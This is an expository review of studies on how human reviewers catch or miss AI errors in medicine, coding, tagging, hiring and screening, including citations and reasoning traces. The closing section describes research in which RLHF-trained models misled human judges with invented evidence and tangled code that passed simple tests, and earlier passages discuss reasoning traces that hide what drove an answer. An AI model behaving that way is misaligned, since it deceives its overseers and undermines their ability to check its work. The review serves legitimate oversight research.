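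*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) simulated such a breakdown. Forty-eight participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with suggestions from a system. The researchers described the system as 96% accurate but had set its suggestions by hand. Nine of the first ten suggestions were right, then six of the next ten, five of the next ten, and none of the last ten. For the last ten recordings, the picture of the heart sound on the screen also came from a different recording than the audio, as an extra sign that something had broken.

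Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block of ten to 58% in the last. In the first block they did worse than the system, which was right 90% of the time, so they must have overridden between 10% and 21% of its correct suggestions, depending on how often they caught the one wrong suggestion. In the last block every suggestion was wrong, so their accuracy was also their catch rate. That rate is higher than the physicians' one third, but there were only two possible answers, so random guessing would have caught half of the errors.

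Schlicker and colleagues also compared participants with a group working unaided. In the three later blocks, participants did better than the failing system but worse than the unaided group.

Half of the participants had to record their own answer before they saw the system's suggestion. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think for themselves. It made no difference overall, although the researchers expected it to help. In the last block, participants who answered first scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the suggestion first. The independent judgements of those who answered first were about as accurate as before, but they then abandoned some of them.

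The kidney doctors in the trial by Bentegeac and colleagues also answered first, and they almost never gave up a right answer for a wrong suggestion. Perhaps a doctor who has reasoned their way to a diagnosis is less likely to abandon it than one who thinks they heard a faint murmur. Writing down an answer first is no use if the person doesn't trust it when the machine's answer is different.

That seems to have happened with the heart sounds. Participants' confidence in their own classifications had fallen significantly by the third block, but their trust in the system did not fall significantly until the fourth. Those who answered before seeing a suggestion lost confidence even in their initial answers, although those answers were no less accurate.

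Given what the participants had heard about the system, it was reasonable for them to doubt themselves. A doctor who classifies 80% of heart sounds correctly and believes that the system gets 96% right should expect the system to be right in about six out of seven disagreements, if their errors are independent. In any single case, it is therefore sensible for the doctor to assume they misheard. A breakdown would show up in the number of disagreements, which would rise from about two cases in ten to eight in ten as the system's accuracy fell from 96% to zero, but someone who judges one case at a time is unlikely to keep count. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 did when the researchers asked directly about changes.

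Self-doubt is still an interpretation, and Schlicker and colleagues call these findings exploratory. They measured confidence and trust but did not manipulate either. Everyone went through the blocks in the same order, so tiredness could also have lowered confidence. The mismatched pictures may account for some of the drop in the last block. Schlicker and colleagues describe the participants as physicians, but 37.5% were final-year medical students. Adjusting for work experience did not change the conclusions, but it can't show how cardiologists would have done.

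Real hospitals have overlooked failures of this kind. The Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, ran in hundreds of US hospitals before anyone evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that when researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Clinicians saw the alerts one patient at a time and could not see how the model performed overall.

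### What the output leaves out

Reviewers do much better when the error is visible in the text. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), Ma, Koedinger and colleagues asked 20 professionals at a large technology company to improve a plan for a data analysis and then to criticise a finished analysis. The researchers had planted eight flaws, five of them visible in the text. For example, the plan excluded everyone who had never used a piece of software, although the aim was to study who had adopted it. Between 5 and 14 of the 20 participants raised each of these five flaws.

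Readers could find the other three flaws only by comparing a claim with its evidence. Three people noticed that a chart's scale made trivial differences look large. Nobody noticed that the code did not do what the accompanying text claimed, or that the write-up never stated the main result, which was that there was no relationship. Across all participants, the catch rate was 51% for the flaws in the text and 5% for the rest. The exact figures mean little because there were so few flaws of each kind and some are partly matters of taste, but the gap is very wide.

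Earlier in the session, the same people had used a coding agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The data didn't record who had left, and the instructions stated this. Fifteen participants trained a model. In 11 of their analyses, the agent had made up a "leaver" label from some of the columns that the model then used to predict it. The model was largely predicting its own inputs, so its high accuracy meant nothing. None of those 11 participants noticed, though Ma and colleagues classed four of them as experts. Reading closely was not enough to find the problems. One designer kept reading while admitting, "I don't understand it and cannot really pick out issues".

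When the AI misses something, reviewers can even do worse than they would without it. In a study of ten British breast-screening readers, which Sánchez also covers, each reader examined 60 sets of images with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI failed to flag, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it. They seem to have taken the absence of a prompt as reassurance. The study is small, and the researchers deliberately chose images on which the AI made many errors, but unlike the trial by Qazi and colleagues, it compares bad AI help with no AI help.

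Biro and colleagues' experiment leaves open whether omissions are harder to catch than false statements. The replies about the blood clot and the sick child failed to flag an emergency, while the misspelled drug name and the outdated vaccine advice were errors in the text. According to the medical reference service epocrates, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with each of the four errors. A misspelled drug name is also easy to overlook.

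AI reviewers appear to share the weakness. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test in which AI systems looked for 100 planted errors in psychology papers. The first set of errors was too easy to find. Making harder ones required deleting text from the papers, such as the sentence explaining how the main outcome was calculated. This matters because omissions made up most of the severe errors in the medical plans that Wu and colleagues examined.

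Critics of LLM review often add that fluent prose hides such gaps. In Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), the computer scientist Sarah Preum says that "AI can sound like a doctor but not think like one". The worry is plausible, but how much fluency adds is unknown, because none of these experiments compared polished output with clumsy output and Sánchez found no study that tested the effect directly. People can defer to a system even without prose, since those in the heart-sound and mammogram experiments followed wrong suggestions that consisted only of a label.

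### Differences between reviewers

Reviewers differ widely in how many errors they catch. In the programming experiment, beginners fixed 17% of silent errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Being used to AI agents made no difference, so knowledge of the work seems to matter more than familiarity with the tool.

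Individual participants were also inconsistent. Of the 35 with two usable results, 16 fixed one silent error but not the other, six fixed both and 13 fixed neither. The error mattered as much as the reviewer, since participants fixed 75% of the errors in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest.

An organisation gains less from adding reviewers when they tend to miss the same errors. If each reviewer independently caught a third of errors, two would catch 56% between them and three would catch 70%. Those shares are lower when some errors are hard for everyone to catch. In Ma and colleagues' study, all 20 participants missed the same two flaws, so having all 20 review the same output would not have caught them.

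Good reviewers are also hard to identify. The physician who corrected all four of Biro's drafts may have been unusually careful, or just lucky. Even if all 20 physicians had the same one-in-three chance of catching each error, there would be about a one-in-five chance that at least one of them caught all four.

In the heart-sound experiment, participants' scores had a standard deviation of 11 points while the system was reliable, roughly what chance would produce with ten recordings each. In the last block, when the system was failing, the standard deviation was 25 points, well above the 16 or so that chance would produce. Some people resisted the failing system far better than others, and their scores while it was reliable would have done little to identify them.

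Reviewers can improve. After their first three tasks, the programmers saw which of their solutions had failed, and the share of silent errors they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They did not check more often in the second round, but they seemed to choose more relevant tests and were better at interpreting the results. Their confidence stayed nearly as high as before. Practice may explain part of the gain, because there was no comparison group without feedback.

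### Rare errors and ordinary work

A visible failure also made the programmers more alert, though perhaps only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came straight after a task in which the automatic test had failed, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people had the sequence with a correct task in between, so Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

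This fits the research on vigilance, in which people miss more errors when errors are rare. They also miss more the longer they watch, as *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) notes in applying the idea to a study of language models. Checking takes effort, and every sound draft makes that effort look wasted, so people check a little less the next time and are no longer looking when an error does come. One of the AI users whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before the experiment said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Rarity may also change what people count as an error, because someone who expects a draft to be sound will want stronger evidence before deciding that it isn't, even if they can tell good from bad as well as ever.

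Biro and colleagues suggest that this happened to the physicians in their study, since most of the drafts were fine. That is an inference, because they did not vary the number of errors. Schlicker and colleagues did, but errors only became more common during their experiment, so it can't show what happens as errors become rare.

Defenders of human review can object that these experiments contain far more errors than ordinary work. Errors affected 22% of the drafts in Biro and colleagues' study, 30% of the main set of mammograms, and half of the cases given to the physicians who received flawed advice. Sánchez therefore warns against treating the mammogram figures as estimates for routine screening.

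The objection is right that fewer errors reach people when the model makes fewer. If 22% of 1,000 drafts are wrong and reviewers catch a third of those, about 147 wrong replies go out. If 2% are wrong, about 13 do. But the objection does not show that reviewers catch a larger share of the errors, and if the vigilance research applies to drafts, they catch a smaller share when errors are rarer. If they caught only one in six, about 17 of the 20 wrong replies would go out.

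Other features of lab experiments probably make reviewers look worse than they are. No real patient was at risk, and one programmer admitted making less effort because the tasks felt low-stakes. Doctors at work may know the patient and can look at the full record. But they are also tired, interrupted and short of time, conditions that most experiments leave out.

Mammography allows a rough comparison between laboratory studies and practice. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, which Sánchez reviews, screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard procedure, in which two people read each image. The AI's help outweighed any harm it did to the readers' vigilance. This result is a strong reason not to infer from the laboratory studies that AI makes screening worse, but it doesn't measure how many of the AI's errors the readers caught.

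Evidence from LLMs in clinics is more limited. In live pilots, doctors used drafts infrequently and edited them often, which hardly suggests that they approve whatever appears. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which a computer analysis could barely distinguish notes by doctors who had a chatbot's help from notes by doctors who didn't. The paper treats this as compelling evidence that the doctors weren't adopting the model's text directly. They may still have missed its errors, and finding out would require counting the errors it made. Known failures, such as court filings with invented citations, show that some errors get through, but calculating the share would require the same kind of count.

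A reviewer who catches a third of errors can still be useful, but their approval adds less assurance than it may seem to. If 10% of a model's drafts are wrong, about 7% of the drafts this reviewer approves will still be wrong.

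## What happens to a reviewer's judgement when there is no single right answer?

Researchers can plant an error in a draft only if people agree on what counts as an error. People don't agree on this for much of the work that organisations now pass through a model. Two sensible managers will interview different candidates, two funders will back different proposals, and two moderators will disagree about whether a comment is hateful. The surgeon who kept a draft's hair-washing advice was choosing between two defensible answers.

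When a task has no single right answer, a reviewer's view may shift toward the model's through anchoring or deference. Each decision still looks reasonable, so counting errors would not reveal the shift. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026), a paper on how companies choose among new ideas, describes the failures of screening as "by construction, invisible". Nobody builds the rejected idea, so nobody learns that it would have worked. Detecting a shift in reviewers' judgement requires comparing reviewers who saw the model's suggestion with people who judged the same items without it.

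### Ten reviewers, one suggestion

Suppose ten moderators judge a borderline comment on their own, and six call it hateful. Now suppose that nine of the ten would have called it hateful if they had first seen a model's suggestion of "hateful". Three of the four moderators who rejected that label on their own would have accepted it after seeing the suggestion.

The majority verdict is the same, so an organisation that records only verdicts won't notice any change. But it can no longer tell that the comment was a close call. If the model had suggested "not hateful" and moved three people the other way, the panel would have voted seven to three to leave the comment up. The suggestion would have decided the outcome, and either result would have looked like a comfortable majority.

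Disagreement between reviewers is also useful because it can prompt a discussion. At MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social start-ups, two people usually screen each application separately and meet only if they disagree (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025, *The Narrative AI Advantage?*). If ten reviewers are split six to four, two picked at random disagree 53% of the time (24 of the 45 possible pairs). If they are split nine to one, two picked at random disagree 20% of the time (9 of 45). If opinion shifted from the first split to the second, more than half of the discussions that might have rescued a good application would not take place.

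The example also shows why agreement between person and model is a poor measure of the model once the person has seen its answer. Agreement has risen from 60% to 90%, and the model is no better than it was. If a share *p* of reviewers would agree with the model unprompted, and a share *s* of the rest switch when they see its answer, measured agreement is

*p* + (1 − *p*)*s*

Here *p* is 0.6 and *s* is 0.75. A much worse model that only 20% of people would agree with unprompted would still reach 80% agreement with equally pliable reviewers. The organisation can't separate *p* from *s* using the final figure alone. It also needs some answers from people who haven't seen the model's.

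### Grading a model against people who saw its answers

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured this inflation. They mainly used 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination, which online workers tagged with whichever of 20 themes applied, such as mistrust or wanting to get back to normal. Five people tagged each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. A comparison group saw no suggestions. Other groups saw GPT-4's tags as a plain list, as a list labelled as AI-generated, or already highlighted on the form. The experiment involved 410 people in total, including tests with a second model and a second set of conversations, from Boston.

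In the comparison group, which could not see the tags GPT-4 had proposed, a majority chose 40% of them. Among people who could see the tags, a majority chose 81% to 87%. All five people chose a proposed tag 8% of the time when they could not see the proposals and 38% of the time when the form highlighted it.

Schroeder and colleagues then graded GPT-4 using the people's tags as the answer key, which is how developers often test a model. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's tags that are in the key with the share of the key's tags that the model found. GPT-4's tags were identical in both comparisons, but it scored 0.47 against the unaided group and 0.79 against people who had reviewed its suggestions. On a theme about trust in community organisations, its score went from 0.28 to 0.82.

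Two common checks would have missed the problem. Researchers usually treat agreement among taggers as a sign of reliability, but agreement goes up when everyone sees the same suggestion. Comparing the output with a second model's would also have missed it, because GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 agreed with each other (0.62) more than either agreed with the unaided group.

The shift also changed how common some motives appeared to be in the conversations. In the unaided tags, "basing decisions on data" was the rarest of three personal motives for getting vaccinated, with 4 occurrences. In the tags made with GPT-4's list in view, it had 19 and tied for second. A health department that planned a campaign from the second set of tags might have relied on statistics that few residents seemed to care about.

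In the New York experiments, people who saw suggestions were more confident in their answers than people who worked unaided, and thought they understood the community better. They were not obviously careless, and a manager watching for haste or doubt would not have seen either. They did about as well on test questions with near-unanimous answers. They spent 66 to 79 seconds on each excerpt with GPT-4's tags, compared with 54 seconds unaided, though an extra question about the suggestions may explain the difference in time.

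The participants were online workers with no tie to the communities, and people already agree only moderately on the task they did. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that specialists might be harder to sway.

### Choices that look fair one at a time

This kind of review is already normal in hiring. In *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (University of Washington, 2025), researcher Kyra Wilson cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review.

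Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested how such a review affects a biased recommendation. They gave 528 people a job description and four minutes to pick three of five candidates for interview. Four candidates were about equally qualified, and the fifth lacked the qualifications. Of the four, two were white men and the other two were both Asian, both Black or both Hispanic. Anyone who passed over the fifth candidate therefore had to pick two people from one group and one from the other.

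All participants first chose without AI, then with recommendations that were balanced, moderately biased or severely biased, in random order. The bias matched common American stereotypes about race and status for some participants and contradicted them for others. The researchers simulated the recommendations but based the moderate bias on how real language models had ranked résumés.

For high-status jobs, participants favoured white candidates an estimated 49% of the time, both without AI and with balanced AI recommendations. The rate rose to 75% when the AI was moderately biased toward white candidates and 90% when it was severely biased toward them. When the AI was biased against white candidates, the rate fell to 25% under moderate bias and 9% under severe bias. Under moderate bias, participants' rate was statistically indistinguishable from the AI's. Under severe bias, the AI recommended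 only one group, and participants favoured that group slightly less often than the AI did.

In any single case, following the recommendation did not harm the employer. The candidates were about equally good, and someone with four minutes needs some way to choose between them. An auditor who checked one decision would find nothing to object to in the three names. The discrimination appears only across many decisions, and each participant made four. The experiment is also limited because the AI never recommended the unqualified candidate. People might resist a biased recommendation much more if it meant hiring someone plainly worse.

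Participants who rated the recommendations as poor were still strongly influenced by them. When the recommendations were severely biased against white candidates for high-status jobs, these participants were about 45 percentage points less likely to favour those candidates. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, a commentary by the researchers, concludes that people cannot adequately identify AI bias that enters their own decisions. The ratings are only indirect evidence for this, since a person can spot a bias and still go along with it.

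The loss of independent judgement is worse for applicants when many employers use the same model. Suppose an applicant applies to ten employers, and the reviewer at each has a 60% chance of rejecting them. If the reviewers judge independently, all ten reject the applicant about 0.6% of the time. If a shared suggestion raises each reviewer's chance of rejecting to 90%, all ten reject the applicant about 35% of the time. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Why the same hiring algorithm rejects the same people everywhere*, found a similar pattern in 4 million applications processed by one vendor. The algorithm rejected applicants for all ten positions they sought far more often than chance would predict. These were the algorithm's decisions, so how much of the pattern would remain after human review depends on how closely reviewers follow the algorithm.

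### When moving toward the model is an improvement

Defenders of review can argue that convergence improves decisions if unaided reviewers are prejudiced, inconsistent or badly informed and the model is better. The hiring experiment partly supports this, because people followed the AI in both directions, so a balanced model could presumably make a biased reviewer more balanced. But the experiment couldn't show such a correction, because participants already chose evenly without help. In the tagging experiment, anyone choosing among 20 themes will overlook some, and GPT-4's list may have reminded people of themes that were present. Schroeder and colleagues accept that convergence may be harmless, but they want researchers to have reason to think the model applies a concept more correctly than people do.

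Lane and colleagues had 228 people screen 48 real entries to an MIT Solve health competition, with a timer set to two and a half minutes per entry. Seventy-two of the screeners were staff, judges or others affiliated with the programme, and the rest were mostly students. Each person worked under two of three conditions: alone, with GPT-4's pass or fail verdict, or with the verdict and written reasons for it.

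Screeners working alone agreed with GPT-4's verdict, which they had not seen, 54% of the time. Agreement rose to 73% when they saw the verdict and 75% when they also saw reasons. The verdict influenced them most when GPT-4 rejected an entry on a matter of opinion, such as whether it was good enough to deserve a judge's time. Screeners working alone passed 76% of those entries. Screeners were 20 percentage points more likely to reject them after seeing the verdict, and 32 points more likely after seeing the verdict with reasons. GPT-4 influenced people affiliated with the programme about as much as the others.

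Some of that movement was for the better. Experts had separately rated all the entries, and screeners with AI help picked ones that the experts rated more highly, according to co-author Charles Ayoubi in ESSEC Knowledge's *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox*. But GPT-4 also rejected some entries that the experts thought were good, and seeing its reasons made screeners less likely to override those rejections. Screeners who saw only the verdict overrode it about 80% of the time, compared with about 40% for those who also saw reasons.

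The project's successive papers differ on whether people who saw the AI's verdict with reasons chose better than people working alone. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025) reports that they did, as did people who saw only the verdict. The earlier paper reports an advantage only for the verdict-only group, and so does the newest version, according to Wright (2026) in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*. In all three, adding reasons did not improve choices over the verdict alone.

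GPT-4's strictness also depended partly on the cut-off the researchers chose. They set it to fail more than half of the entries, though they call the exact threshold "somewhat arbitrary", and GPT-4 passed 42%, compared with 68% for screeners working alone. The screeners who moved toward GPT-4's decisions were therefore partly following the organisers' wish for a shorter list, and a different cut-off would have shifted their decisions differently. An organisation may want that, but the shift is not evidence that the model's assessments were better informed.

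At least some of the screeners seem to have noticed the AI's influence on their judgement. In interviews afterwards, several suggested that people should form their own opinion before seeing the AI's. Lane and colleagues also collected a confidence rating for every decision, but they adjusted for it in their analysis rather than treating it as a result.

To test whether reviewers are learning from a model or deferring to it, an organisation can give some of them deliberately poor suggestions. Reviewers who are learning should move towards the suggestions more when the model is right than when it is wrong. Ayoubi's override figures come close to such a test. The people who decide what counts as right must not have seen the model's answer, or the test will again be circular. In the New York project, the community workers who wrote the list of themes had also tagged the conversations. Comparing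 their tags with those of both groups of online workers would show whether GPT-4's suggestions brought the online workers closer to what the community workers had meant.

Later results are another way to check a reviewer's judgement, but employers learn how well someone performs only if they hire them. Checking for wrongful rejections would mean letting a few rejected candidates or proposals through at random. Expert panels avoid that problem but may make the same mistakes as the model. *Innovating with Generative AI* cites research showing that people associate novelty with impracticality even when they say they value creative thinking, so a panel and a model could both reject the same original idea. The 2025 paper on the oversight paradox reports signs that written reasons made screeners reject more of the promising but unconventional entries.

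For some questions, there is no standard that everyone would accept. If the four moderators who saw nothing hateful in the comment were the only ones who spoke the dialect it was written in, their disagreement was the most useful information the panel had. After the model's suggestion, only one of the four still reported it.

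## Do citations, explanations and reasoning traces help a reviewer judge?

Many tools now attach citations, a short explanation, or a reasoning trace, which is the text a model writes on the way to its answer (also called a chain of thought). In the MIT Solve results, screeners who saw GPT-4's written reasons overrode its bad rejections less often than screeners who saw only its verdict. This gives some reason to doubt a common reply to worries about deference, that reviewers needn't take an answer on trust because the tool also explains it.

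Critics' transparency claim is that the reviewer sees an output and an account of it, but not the process that produced them. Suppose the draft that tells a cataract patient to fast for six hours also links to an anaesthesia guideline. Did the model base its advice on the guideline, or did it settle on six hours and find the guideline afterwards? Can the doctor check the link, or is the guideline forty pages long? Does the link help the doctor tell good advice from bad, or only make them quicker to press send? The answers can differ, because a link added afterwards can still show whether the advice is right if it leads to the relevant sentence, and an accurate record of a bad calculation can persuade someone who doesn't redo the sums.

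### Does written reasoning show what drove the answer?

Researchers call a model's account of its reasoning faithful when it reflects what led the model to its answer. To test this, they often add a hint to the question, such as a remark that an expert favours option B, and see whether the model picks B without mentioning the hint. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) summarises this research and reports that models often do this. Models can also keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. But the reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer right, so a reviewer can probably learn more from the trace of a hard calculation than from the trace of a judgement the model could have made without it.

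*Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes another test, which is to change the factor given as decisive in the reasoning. If a model wrote that it had rejected an applicant for lack of experience, adding experience should change the result.

Training partly explains the mismatch. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) points out that the developers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, rewarded correct answers in the right format without directly assessing the content of the reasoning. A trace can help the model reach the answer without being a valid argument for it.

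Du and colleagues also measured how much each step in a trace mattered. They cut the trace off before and after a step, had the model finish it about 50 times from each point, and counted how often it reached its original answer. The step's importance, or "advantage", is

*A* = *Q* − *V*

where *V* is the chance of reaching that answer before the step and *Q* is the chance after it. In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and the chance did not change. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of one point, and the chance rose from about 52% to 94%. The two remarks look equally important on the page.

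LLM judges that read reasoning traces identified the important steps better than a simple baseline, but fell far short of the best performance possible on the data. A model trained for this task did fairly well on traces that ended in a wrong answer and poorly on the rest. The traces came from small models solving maths problems, and no people took part, so the result is only indirect evidence about human reviewers.

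Many reviewers never see the reasoning trace. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) note in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seems to be a summary of it. These reviewers are reading a summary of a trace that is itself an uncertain guide to what the model did.

### When a citation seems to support the answer

Citations look more promising, because a reviewer can check a source without knowing anything about the model. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with CORA, a system that searches medical texts to answer questions and cites the passages it used. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, making 736 decisions in all. For each question, they first recorded their own answer.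 They then saw CORA's answer and its cited passages, marked whether each passage supported that answer, and kept or changed their own answer.

The 46 physicians' overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong, while 498 answers stayed right and 105 stayed wrong. Individually, 37 physicians improved and one got worse.

To see when physicians should have listened to CORA, Chanda and colleagues used two measures.

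- *Relative AI reliance* covers the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
- *Relative self-reliance* covers the cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share in which the person kept their own answer.

Ideally, AI reliance and self-reliance would both be 100%. Someone who always defers to the AI scores 100% on AI reliance and zero on self-reliance, and someone who always ignores it scores the reverse. The physicians' two scores were close overall, at 64.3% and 64.6%, but they diverged when the cases were split by whether the physician thought at least one passage supported CORA's answer.

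| | Physician saw a supporting citation | Physician saw none |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance (CORA right, physician wrong at first) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Relative self-reliance (CORA wrong, physician right at first) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians were much more likely to accept correct advice, and much less likely to resist wrong advice, when a citation appeared to support it. They gave up a right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where a citation seemed to support a wrong answer.

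The bottom row is based on only 48 decisions, and the 34.8% could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 53%. It is also an association, because Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive citations at random. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so a doctor who was already being persuaded by that answer may have rated the passage as more supportive. No group saw CORA's answers without citations, and no group reconsidered their own answers without CORA's help, so the study can't show how much of the overall gain came from the citations.

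Trusting a supportive citation was usually sensible. CORA was right on 92.9% of questions where most raters saw support and 65.8% of the others. When a physician saw support and only one of them, the physician or CORA, was right, it was CORA in 121 of 144 cases. But a passage can be about the right disease and drug without establishing the answer, and physicians did not reliably notice when this happened. They also rejected correct answers when they saw no support. Of the 75 such cases where only one of them was right, CORA was right in 50, and physicians rejected its answer in 33 of those 50.

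CORA was wrong in 92 decisions, and physicians ended up right in 31 of them. This catch rate of 34% is about the same as that of the physicians who reviewed drafted patient messages. In the 644 decisions where CORA was right, physicians using it ended up wrong in 67, a false override rate of 10%. CORA's own answers were right 87.5% of the time. The assisted physicians did worse than that, but better than they had alone. In the 44 decisions where both CORA and the physician were wrong at the start, no physician reached the right answer, although they had just read passages from guidelines or a textbook.

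*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a more encouraging result from an experiment that did randomise sources. Its 308 participants saw difficult factual questions with right or wrong LLM answers, with or without an explanation, and with or without clickable sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources made them rely less on wrong answers and more on right ones, though the increase for right answers was smaller than with explanations.

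This is compatible with the CORA study because Kim and colleagues compared answers with and without sources, while Chanda and colleagues compared citations that looked supportive with citations that didn't. Sources could reduce over-reliance on average, but people could still accept wrong answers whose sources look convincing.

### Explanations and traces

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from scans and short descriptions. One group had no AI. The other three groups saw GPT-4's output as either one diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with brief justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The step-by-step group scored 12.2 percentage points higher than the group without AI and 7.2 points higher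 than the group given little or no explanation. Neither of the other two groups with AI clearly did better than the group without it.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors, but their figures support this only weakly. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists shown step-by-step reasoning adopted its diagnosis 30.4% of the time. Those shown the bare diagnosis adopted it 25.0% or 30.6% of the time, depending on whether the few words around it were correct. The step-by-step group also had slightly better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned in steps and 75% when it didn't. An analysis that adjusted for this still favoured step-by-step reasoning. But the reasoning had no significant effect in cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format, although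 those cases left less room for an effect.

When a correct diagnosis came with a step-by-step explanation, radiologists followed it 94.0% of the time if the explanation contained errors and 90.8% if it didn't. If they were using the explanation to check the diagnosis, they should have followed it less often when the explanation was faulty.

The ranked list did worst at protecting people from errors. When its first suggestion was wrong, radiologists adopted it in 63% to 80% of cases. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options looks complete, so people stop considering others. GPT-4 alone did better than every group of radiologists.

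Palod and colleagues asked high-school graduates, who could rarely check the answers themselves, to judge a model's answers to difficult exam problems in maths, physics and chemistry. Half the answers were wrong, and each of five groups of 25 people saw something different.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
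| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces are persuasive but not informative. The results for the one-sided argument fit that conclusion, since it raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. But the full trace raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones. Acceptance of wrong answers was lowest when reviewers saw arguments for and against, but with roughly 100 judgements behind each figure, that seven-point drop could easily be chance.

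People were poor at telling whether a reasoning trace had helped them. They judged 55.8% of answers correctly when they found the trace helpful and 66.7% when they found it unhelpful. They also accepted more answers when they found it helpful (86.7%, compared with 35.6%).

Reviewers' preferences don't reliably show which format helps them find errors. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had 50 people look for planted errors in reasoning presented in six formats. With plain step-by-step reasoning, participants located 95.5% of the errors and raised false alarms on 7.7% of the sound traces. With a plan followed by its execution, they located 57.1% and raised false alarms on 19.2%. Yet slightly more people preferred the plan (13, against 11 for the plain steps). The 95.5% is less surprising given that the solutions averaged only about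 four steps, whereas the model Du and colleagues studied wrote hundreds of steps with its reasoning mode on.

Length matters more for agents, which are models that use tools such as web search. Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, showed three physicians the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 on 315 cases, with and without tools. The physicians preferred the version with tools in 84.1% of cases, most often because it cited literature or guidelines. When they rejected its reasoning, they usually complained that it was repetitive and took too long to read. This problem is likely to get worse as agents' logs grow.

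The version with tools was right in only 34.9% of cases. The physicians also ranked its decisions against those of two other models, and put it first in 49 of the 205 cases where it was wrong. Yan and colleagues call this over-reliance, though the physicians may only have thought it the least bad of the three. The physicians put it first in 105 of the 110 cases where it was right, so they clearly favored correct decisions. Still, about a third of its decisions that they ranked first were wrong. Tools did little to prevent this, since the physicians ranked wrong decisions first about as often for the version with tools (23.9%) as for the version without (27.4%). Yan and colleagues used o3 because newer models hide the details of their tool use.

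### Training on approval

The way developers train models can make answers more convincing without making them more correct. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and developers train the language model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. If raters miss errors in confident, well-organised answers, this training rewards confidence and organisation as well as correctness, and approval becomes a weaker sign of quality.

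*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known demonstration that training can lead people to accept more wrong answers. The researchers trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, then asked people to judge the results within 3 to 10 minutes. Training raised people's approval by 6 to 14 points but barely changed correctness. The share of wrong story answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one version and from 46.7% to 70.2% in another. For programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The trained models invented more believable evidence and wrote tangled code that still passed the simple tests people tried.

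In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll checked the code behind these numbers and found serious flaws. The training process cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered, and the reward model never saw the stories. The model being trained therefore usually had no way to find the right answer, and training could reward it only for sounding right. In their full account on the ICLR conference blog, they report that after they fixed these problems and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but dispute how strongly ordinary training brings this about.

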